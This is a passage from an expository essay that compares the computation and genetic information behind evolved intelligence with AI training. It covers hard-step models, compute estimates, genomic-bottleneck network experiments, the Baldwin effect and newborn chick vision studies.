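By 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing that the evolution of intelligence suggests people can build it too. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that because evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

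In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reasoning covers two plans. Engineers might rerun evolution on fast computers, which would take enough computing power to match natural selection's search. Or they might use some other method and treat evolution's success only as a sign that the problem is not extremely hard. Gradient-based training belongs to the second plan, so its supporters don't need to show that rerunning evolution is feasible.

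Both plans assume that physical processes alone made the human mind. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, argues that many people accept evolution but still talk as if real understanding or creativity could not come from physical parts. If evolution was unguided, it built every part of human thought from such parts, in small steps. Masley adds that selection could hardly have used anything non-physical, because anything non-physical would need effects strong enough to change how well organisms reproduce, yet too weak for any physics experiment to have detected.

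This is a good argument against the claim that machine minds are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show how long a search for them would take or how much evolution depended on luck.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The mere existence of humans may be very weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, any intelligent observers would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved on nearly every planet with life.

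How weak this evidence is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so its evolution on Earth favours neither possibility. Traits that observers don't need are more informative. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then multiplies the odds in favour of 100 percent by 100.

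Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, vastly more planets would have observers like humans, so the assumption favours this hypothesis despite almost any contrary evidence. But it also leads to other very strong conclusions, such as that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. People who reject this reasoning have to look at the history of life on Earth instead.

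### Crows, octopuses and hard steps

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The crow and human lines split about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These are examples of convergent evolution, in which separate lines evolve similar traits independently.

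Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but this selection effect does not guarantee that it also evolved separately in octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat such convergence as evidence that evolving complex learning, memory and tool use from a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard.

This evidence doesn't cover human intelligence, which has evolved only once. That may be because the first species to reach it takes over the niche, but it may also be because the last steps are hard. An octopus brain might work in a way that further evolution couldn't improve to human level, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. The separate lines also descend from the same worm. Eyes have evolved in many lines, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which that common ancestor already had. Intelligence in every clever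 animal could likewise depend on some equally obscure trait that the worm had by luck.

The timing of human evolution gives a further clue. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a sequence of hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among planets where n such steps all happen in time, the share that finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is

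f^n.

Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, if the planet stays habitable for roughly another billion years. If there were seven hard steps, about 21 percent of the planets that complete them all would do so that early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1 percent, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. The timing therefore fits a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

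The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A step that would normally take a trillion years looks the same as one that would take ten billion, because observers exist only on planets that got through it quickly. Carter also drew the less encouraging conclusion that intelligence does not usually evolve in much less time than a planet has. If it did, most observers should find themselves early in their planet's life, and humans do not.

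How much evolution's luck matters for AI depends on when the hard steps happened. Engineers don't have to reinvent the cell, so extreme luck at the origin of life would hardly matter to them. Luck in the design of the first neurons might, because octopuses and humans inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor instead of evolving them separately.

### Counting evolution's operations

Even if evolution was not unusually lucky, its search may have been enormous. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate every nervous system that has existed, reasoning that testing an organism means running its brain. They counted neurons instead of organisms because bacteria have no brains to simulate.

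| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10^19 |
| Neurons in each, using a fruit fly's number | 10^5 |
| Allowance for all other animals | × 10 |
| FLOP per second to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10^10 |
| Seconds in a billion years | 3 × 10^16 |

The product is between about 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, and one with realistic electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million. Modelling each neuron in several compartments raises that by three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while modelling groups of neurons together could lower the simple model's figure by two or three.

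Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to do all this in one year, or about 10^38.5 to 10^51.5 FLOP in total. The low end is about a thousand times smaller than their listed factors produce, but this discrepancy makes little difference to their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were increasing in power tenfold every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would barely reach the bottom of the range.

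Which animals are counted affects the estimate as much as the neuron model does. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with under 10^18 neurons between them. At 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, simulating that many for 6 million years would take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. The same neuron model applied to all animals for a billion years gives about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Starting from something like an ape would therefore reduce the computation by nine orders of magnitude, but would require already having an ape-like system.

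The estimate also leaves out bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate. Simulating them down to the molecules would take vastly more computation than simulating the brains. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this is necessary, since an artificial environment built to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of the ancestral one.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* used similar reasoning to predict when powerful AI might arrive. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. Her estimate for a single human lifetime was about 10^24 FLOP, based on a brain doing the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years). These were guesses about how much computation future training runs might need, and they can now also be compared with real runs.

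### What training uses today

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more. If those models used three times 10^26 FLOP, the comparison with evolution would change by only half an order of magnitude.

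The computation needed for a given level of performance is also falling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, separates the effects of more computation and better software by comparing the capabilities of successive models with the computation used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better software cuts the computation needed by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP one year needs about 1.7 × 10^25 the next. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate alongside older ones of about threefold, and reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

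These rates may not hold at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If many real improvements behave like this, a sixfold efficiency gain at the frontier does not mean that small runs have become six times as efficient.

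Pretraining loss is another measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity, a form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent a year.

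gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. On this account the steep fall is a company catching up. The objection is a serious one, because the change of slope coincides with the first model to benefit from that research. Whichever explanation is right, 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to be the least that today's capabilities could cost.

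### Fifteen orders of magnitude

Subtracting exponents gives the size of the gap between a training run and each biological estimate.

| Biological estimate | FLOP | Compared with a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime (Cotra's 2020 report) | 10^24 | 2 orders less |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 10^35 | 9 orders more |
| All nervous systems (Cotra's 2020 report) | 10^41 | 15 orders more |
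| All nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom) | 10^38.5 to 10^51.5 | 12.5 to 25.5 orders more |

Training a leading model may therefore use about a hundred times the computation of a human lifetime, and about a millionth of a billionth of what evolution used. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 25 years.

This comparison slightly overstates the gap. Evolution's total includes every insect that died without offspring, while the 10^26 figure covers one successful training run and none of the failed experiments that preceded it. Those experiments should be counted if research is AI's counterpart to evolution, as Kaznatcheev and Kording propose. But even if they used as much computation as 10,000 full runs, the gap would still be 11 orders of magnitude.

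One explanation is that evolution searched wastefully. It did not select directly for intelligence, which uses energy, slows growth and brings little benefit to animals that die young. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of the search went into contests between immune systems and parasites, that mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and that evolution had no way to use the similarities between the effects of different mutations. They thought an engineer who avoided such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could find no basis for choosing between these numbers.

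The bowl-shaped problem from the previous section suggests that gradient descent could need far less computation than evolution used. With 100 million parameters, blind mutation needs about 340 million trials to get halfway to a target that gradient descent can reach in one step, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude. Real problems suit gradient descent less well, so this figure is only an illustration, not an estimate of how much computation evolution wasted.

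Another explanation is that the training data contains the results of evolution's search. People wrote most of it, using brains that evolution had produced and knowledge that their cultures had accumulated. A model that learns from their text skips the part of the process that required the most computation.

Training may also have used less computation than evolution because it has produced less. A model that writes software may still lack many of a crow's abilities, and most of evolution's computation went into nervous systems that control bodies. This cannot be the whole explanation, since AI has done things that very few people could. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

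Each of these explanations could account for some of the 15 orders of magnitude, but they lead to different predictions. If human data explains most of the gap, systems that learn without it should need far more computation to reach a given capability. If the capabilities don't match, there should be tasks that animals do easily and that models fail however much text they are trained on. If waste explains most of the gap, a well-designed search should reach animal abilities with little computation, even without human examples.

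### How much selection can write into a genome

The number of operations in a search is different from the amount of information it produces. Selection can add only a limited amount of information to a genome each generation, because it works through differences in survival and reproduction.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated a rate in 1961. Suppose that a useful variant starts in a fraction p of a population and spreads to everyone. The population has gained log₂(1/p) bits, so a variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 contributes 10 bits. Spreading has a price, which J. B. S. Haldane had worked out in the 1950s. If individuals without the variant have a disadvantage s, then in the simplest case p grows at a rate of sp(1 − p) per generation, while selection removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population. Dividing the deaths by the growth and adding them up from p to 1 gives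 a total of

ln(1/p),

measured in multiples of the population size. The strength of selection cancels out. Every bit costs ln 2, or about 0.69 of a population's worth of deaths, whether the variant spreads quickly or slowly.

Kimura estimated that selection adds about 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation, which corresponds to removing about a fifth of each generation. Over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared, this adds up to about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) applied a similar limit to the brain, which only part of the total selection acts on. Worden concluded that the design information in human and chimpanzee brains differs by at most about 5 kilobytes, too little to specify a language faculty from scratch. If so, human language must rely heavily on abilities that other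 primates already had.

The physicist David MacKay showed that sexual reproduction can greatly raise the limit. In his model, a genome has G bits, fitness is the number of bits in their better state, and only the fitter half of the young survive. The population gains at most about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but with sex it can gain around √G bits, because each death can remove many bad variants at once. For G = 10^8, √G is 10,000.

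At such a rate, the roughly 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would be more than enough to rewrite the whole genome, and Worden's figure of 5 kilobytes would no longer follow. But MacKay's model makes assumptions that favor selection. It assumes that the effects of genes add up and that survival depends on total fitness, not luck. It also describes a population with many bits still in the wrong state, and the gains shrink as the genome approaches its best form. The rate for real animals probably lies between Kimura's and MacKay's, though the total can't exceed the size of the genome, about 6 billion bits.

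By any of these measures, evolution left little information to reproduce. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each holds about 1.3 × 10^11 bits, 20 times the capacity of the genome and over 1,000 times Kimura's total. A network of that size has ample room for whatever information selection added to animals, and engineers could in principle write that information as a modest program.

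Finding that program could still take a great deal of computation. A 128-bit encryption key fits on one line of text, but guessing it takes up to about 3 × 10^38 attempts. Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used and Kimura's estimate of the information selection fixed together imply that animals' nervous systems performed about 10^33 operations per bit. Gradient descent uses far less computation for each bit it extracts from data, but those bits describe the data and may not be the ones that evolution found.

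## What the genome passes on to a newborn brain

The results of natural selection reach a newborn only through the genome, which in humans holds less than a gigabyte of data. Researchers disagree about how much of an animal's ability comes from the genome and how much the animal learns after birth.

### Abilities that appear too early to be learned

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that learning adds to it. He starts with the time available for learning. One AI system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need about four months to collect that many answers, so children must learn to recognise things in some other way. Many AI researchers suspect that children have a powerful method of learning from unlabelled experience.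 Zador replies that most animals have even less time than children. Squirrels leap between trees within months of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start.

Deer mice provide more direct evidence. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents. This rules out teaching by the parents, but the pups may still improve somewhat with practice.

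Early competence has an evolutionary advantage. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and it can breed sooner. Learning is advantageous when it leads to a higher final level, as it does when the environment changes within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

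Inheritance and learning often work together. The rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. These cells form a map of the rat's surroundings. A map appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat goes.

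### Counting the bits

Each base pair in DNA is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.2 billion of them, which gives

3.2 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^9 bits,

or 0.8 gigabytes. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the adult brain at about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10^10), or about 36 bits. A list that gave the target of every synapse would therefore need

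10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits,

or 450 terabytes. The same sum comes out very differently for the roundworm *C. elegans*.

| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 10^14 |
| Bits per address | 8 | 36 |
| Bits in a full wiring list | 6 × 10^4 | 3.6 × 10^15 |
| Bits in the genome | 2 × 10^8 | 6.4 × 10^9 |
| Genome compared with list | over 3,000 times larger | about 560,000 times smaller |

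The worm's genome is large enough to hold a complete list of the connections between the worm's neurons, and genetically similar worms have largely the same wiring. The human genome is far too small to hold such a list for the human brain, even if the whole genome were devoted to it.

Published figures for the human shortfall vary a little. Zador gives at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than these numbers support. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gets 1.3 × 10^16 bits by using longer addresses. The conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of code, since even one bit per synapse would take over 15,000 times the genome's capacity.

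One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human genome, but even a genome that large would be about 14,000 times too small to list the synapses in a human brain. Zador takes the human genome's smaller size as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because evolution must then produce wiring rules general enough to be useful in many situations.

### Rules in place of connections

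A short rule can specify the wiring of a brain of any size. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid with a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. Real neurons carry surface molecules that help growing fibres connect to the right cells, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times.

The genome is too small to store a full wiring diagram of the brain, but that doesn't show how much of the wiring comes from genetic rules and how much from experience or chance. Saying that the genome encodes rules doesn't settle this either, because carrying out a short rule can require a great deal of learning. One of Zador's examples is a one-line instruction to start from the rules of Go and find the strongest network for playing it.

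Simple growth rules explain repeated patterns better than they explain particular skills. It is easy to see how such a rule could tile a retina with identical circuits, but much harder to see how it could give a spider the ability to build a web or a rat its fear of the smell of foxes. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a compact rule can encode a specific skill.

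### A small network that generates a large one

The model uses two networks. The large one, the p-network (for phenotype), performs the task. The small one, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's weights, which set the strength of its connections. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which represents the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces all of the p-network's weights.

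Training alternates between the two:

1. The p-network, which begins with random weights, trains briefly on its task.
2. The g-network trains to predict the p-network's weights from the neurons' labels.
3. The g-network's predictions replace the p-network's weights, and the cycle repeats.

The g-network has too few parameters to memorise the weights, so it has to find regularities in them. For handwritten digits, the researchers repeated the cycle 500 times, then tested an untrained p-network generated by the g-network. The table shows its accuracy on new images. In both tasks, a network with random weights gets about 10 percent right.

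| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 parameters replace 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the g-network had stored a particular arrangement of weights as well as a suitable range of values. On the video game BeamRider, a generated network played almost as well as a trained one at about 3,500-fold compression.

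Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A g-network trained on digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. A g-network trained on the photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights did the same, but the g-network had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

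Compression had another possible benefit in tests with a simulated running cheetah. Networks that started with random weights often learned to make the cheetah tumble or slide on its back to earn the reward for forward speed. Those that came through the bottleneck made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50 percent, the compressed networks adapted faster than copies of the uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn their odd gaits. This fits Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours general solutions, though the compression here was only 4.9-fold.

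The networks started at a higher level on their original task, but the bottleneck did not make them learn faster than other networks. The model therefore explains innate skill better than it explains why young animals learn so quickly.

### Other artificial genomes

The model in *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) is closer to biology. Each neuron expresses certain genes, and a table of gene interactions determines how strongly any two neurons connect. In the most compact version, each gene is active in a region of a two-dimensional sheet, so a neuron's position determines which genes it expresses. About 150 numbers were enough to generate a network of roughly 620,000 weights that recognised over 80 percent of handwritten digits, a 4,000-fold compression.

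Both models probably succeed partly because recognising digits apparently takes little information, however it is encoded. Barabási and colleagues compared their encoding with one that builds the weights from random patterns and has no biological content. On this network, the two did about equally well for a given number of parameters. Compression of a few thousandfold is less than a hundredth of what the human brain would need.

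*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a g-network for a task that requires memory. The network receives a stream of ones and zeros and must report whether the last two digits contain an odd or even number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to about 40. It grows by adding copies of one small module, each handling a longer stretch of digits than the last. The connections within each copy stay fixed, as in a reservoir computer, which trains only the readout from a fixed network, but the links from each module to the next have to differ.

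If engineers directly train the links between neurons in a modular network, the number of parameters grows with the number of modules and with the square of their size. A g-network instead generates each link from the positions of the two neurons and the number of the module, so it needs almost the same number of parameters however many modules there are. The generated links were also more similar from one module to the next, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links. In networks with small modules, the generated links also withstood random damage better. The networks were not fully competent when first generated, because their readouts still had to be trained, and some g-networks took a long time to start learning.

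*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another variant, in which the artificial genome encodes a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single value. This allows for the randomness of biological development, which never produces two identical brains.

All three teams trained their artificial genomes by gradient descent, so natural selection is not the only process that can find a compact genome that encodes good innate wiring. But the results don't show that selection could have found the same rules, because the gradient gives far more guidance than survival does. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is Lamarckian, meaning that what one generation learns changes the genome of the next. They also trained their genomes on a task chosen in advance, so the experiments don't show how to find a genome for everything an animal does.

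### How selection can store a readiness to learn

What a mouse learns does not alter the genes it passes on. Learning can still influence which genes spread, an idea known as the Baldwin effect after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated the effect with a simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 genes, and each gene controls one connection in its brain. A gene can set its connection correctly (1), set it incorrectly (0) or leave it open to learning (?). At the start, half the genes are ?s and a quarter are of each other kind. The brain is useful only if all 20 connections are correct. During its life, an individual makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and stops if it finds the right combination. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to

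1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of guesses it has left. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, with the ?s still open.

Without learning, an individual with 19 of the 20 connections correct does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor partial solutions. The 20 settings have about a million possible combinations, and fifty generations would test at most 50,000 of them.

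Learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless, as Houghton (2024) describes in *Cooperation as well as learning*. About three of the first 1,000 individuals have no incorrect genes. If one of them has ten ?s, it has a 62 percent chance of finding the answer during its life, and its average fitness is about 7.9, while nearly everyone else's is 1. Its genes spread, and descendants with fewer ?s find the answer sooner. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness reached 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with about 1 expected without learning.

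A fitness of 11.6 is the average for an individual with eleven correct genes and nine ?s, so the population had not evolved a fixed answer. Selection removes incorrect genes quickly, but its pressure to replace ?s with correct genes weakens as learning gets easier. An individual with five ?s needs only about 32 guesses and scores 19.4, close to the maximum of 20. These individuals inherit a partly wired brain that can reliably learn the rest.

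The simulation has well-known limits. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that its individuals guess at random, which is not learning in the usual sense. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) disputes the broader claim that learning speeds up evolution. It stresses that the result depends heavily on the fitness formula, which smooths the fitness landscape around the one correct solution. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) notes that without such smoothing, no search method can do much better than random guessing. If partial solutions are already useful, selection can improve them step by step, and learning may slow selection by hiding genetic differences. The simulation shows one way selection can build readiness to learn into the genome, but not how often animals evolved that way.

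The same principle works in networks that learn by gradient descent. In simulations, every network in a population trained for a while on facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly, and selection favoured those that did best afterwards. Their offspring inherited slightly mutated copies of the weights that the parents had before training, so nothing learned passed on directly. After 4,000 generations, the networks knew no more before training than their ancestors had, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to master the facts, down from about 1,600.

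Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse, that compression improved the starting level but left the speed of learning unchanged. Evidently, a network can inherit either innate skill or readiness to learn without the other. Evolving readiness to learn took about 40 million training passes, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, and saved fewer than 1,500. That much computation is worthwhile only if a great many learners share the benefit, as the members of a species do.

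### The case for fitting the data directly

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) put more weight on experience. They argue that brains and artificial networks both succeed by fitting enormous numbers of parameters to enormous amounts of data, without needing to discover the rules behind the data. A cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or about 300 million parameters.

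A learner that has sampled the world widely enough rarely has to go beyond its samples, so it can manage without the underlying rule. To illustrate this, researchers trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range almost perfectly but failed outside it, where a one-parameter formula would have worked. The researchers then replaced the curve beyond the original range with an arbitrary wandering line and trained the network on the whole range. The network fitted the new curve as well, but the formula no longer applied.

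On this view, animals need little inherited knowledge of particular subjects such as faces, numbers or grammar, because building in what they can learn from experience would be wasteful. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports this view for vision.

Hasson and colleagues cite Zador's article and accept that no brain is a blank slate. In their account, evolution supplies the body and its senses, the layout of the circuits, some fixed wiring such as the retina's, and the objectives that learning serves. They disagree with Zador mainly about how specific the inheritance is. Zador points out that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, while Hasson and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys must see faces to develop the brain areas that specialise in them. Both could be true if monkeys inherit a tendency to look at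 faces and develop the specialised areas by doing so.

Direct fit also needs dense sampling, and a newborn has sampled very little. It is a plausible explanation of how a person can recognise about 5,000 faces after years of seeing them, but a poor explanation of how a spider can hunt from birth. The more time an animal has to learn, the less its genome needs to specify, and humans have one of the longest childhoods.

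### What development adds

A real genome builds a brain through development, in which cells divide, move and respond to each other for months or years, whereas an artificial genome produces a finished network in one calculation. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, argue that AI lacks a counterpart to development. They compare machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics. That theory explained how genes spread but included little about how genes build bodies. They argue that machine learning similarly adjusts many parameters with little account of the structure those parameters form.

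Development makes large, workable changes easier in several ways. Some genes act as switches that control where and when other genes are active. By altering the control of eye development in fruit flies, researchers got fairly complete eye-like structures to grow on the wings. The instructions for building an eye already existed, so a new one didn't have to evolve. Some tissues also adjust to whatever grows near them. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), Erden and Faltings explain that a limb begins with the precursors of bone and skin, whose signals guide the other tissues to form around them. A mutation that changes the skeleton therefore doesn't need matching mutations for muscles and nerves. The brain works similarly, growing more synapses than it needs and then pruning the weak ones.

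Erden and Faltings see a faint parallel in gradient descent, which begins with a large pool of random weights and strengthens the useful ones. But this happens only once, and ordinary training cannot generate new variation on top of what a network has learned, so new learning tends to overwrite the old. Organisms can avoid such conflicts by keeping several responses available and using a signal from the environment to select among them.

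The overwriting problem is real, but the comparison understates what current networks can do. In-context learning lets a language model change its behaviour to suit the prompt, much as *Daphnia* changes its growth when predators are near. Erden and Faltings also hold that earlier learning does little to help a network with later tasks, except as a starting point when the tasks are closely related. For large pretrained models, that exception covers many tasks, since Gan and Isola found that small changes to one set of pretrained parameters can improve performance on many of them. The criticism applies better to how networks acquire their structure, because engineers usually fix the layout before training, whereas a brain's layout emerges as it grows.

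Erden and Faltings consider it resource-intensive to evolve artificial genomes and grow networks from them, and so far they see no clear advantage over building the principles of development into the learning system. They have designed two learning systems on those principles, one using switch-like connections and the other using local variation and selection.

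## Whether knowledge of objects can be learned from raw experience

Infants expect objects to keep existing when hidden, to move along unbroken paths and not to pass through one another. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others attribute this to core knowledge, a set of ancient systems for dealing with objects, space, numbers and other agents that are inborn or develop very early. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of a similar grasp of objects in primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks. Supporters of the core knowledge view take this as a sign that the ability is a product of evolution. In 2016, Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines will need a comparable early grasp of physics to learn as people do.

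If knowledge of objects can be learned from ordinary experience, gradient descent might extract it from the same experience. But a network that starts with random weights lacks something important if that knowledge had to come from evolution.

### Measuring surprise

Infants can't report what they expect, so psychologists use a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, the researchers infer surprise. An infant might also look longer at a scene because it prefers how that scene looks, so most experiments begin with trials that make the display familiar.

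Infants pass some tests of object knowledge at five months. By then, an infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours to watch the world, so early success doesn't show that the knowledge is inborn. To find out whether it is inborn or learned, researchers have controlled everything a young animal sees and trained neural networks that have no built-in knowledge of objects.

### Chicks raised with a single object

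Newborn chicks are well suited to the first approach. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that they can walk on their first day and need no caregiver, so an experimenter can control their visual experience from the start.

In an experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone for two weeks in a chamber that had display screens on two walls and contained no solid objects. According to *Computational origins of shape perception*, the laboratory uses grain as food in its chambers because grain doesn't keep a fixed shape. During the first week, each chick saw one virtual object, which turned through a range of 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and staying near it.

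In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. Turning one of these objects can change its image more than replacing it with the other, so matching the raw images would not be enough. The chicks performed well when their object was shown from the familiar angle and from each of the 11 new ones.

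*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities that chicks develop after seeing only one object, including separating an object from its background and expecting a hidden object to still exist (object permanence). Although these results look like strong evidence for inborn knowledge, what the chicks see also matters. In three experiments described in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

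### The same chamber for a machine

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated agent moved around the chamber, turning its body and head, while a head-mounted camera recorded ten small images a second. The researchers collected 80,000 images, or about 2.2 hours of continuous viewing, for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks.

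They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Such networks start with few assumptions about space and usually train on millions of pictures. The training used no labels. For each image, the loss was

−ln [(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ)],

where s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the network's representation of the image is to its representations of the next two, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Lowering this loss makes images from the same 300 milliseconds more alike inside the network and pushes other images apart. Pandey and colleagues chose this interval because neurons keep firing for 100 to 400 milliseconds after an image appears, which would let a brain link each view to the next.

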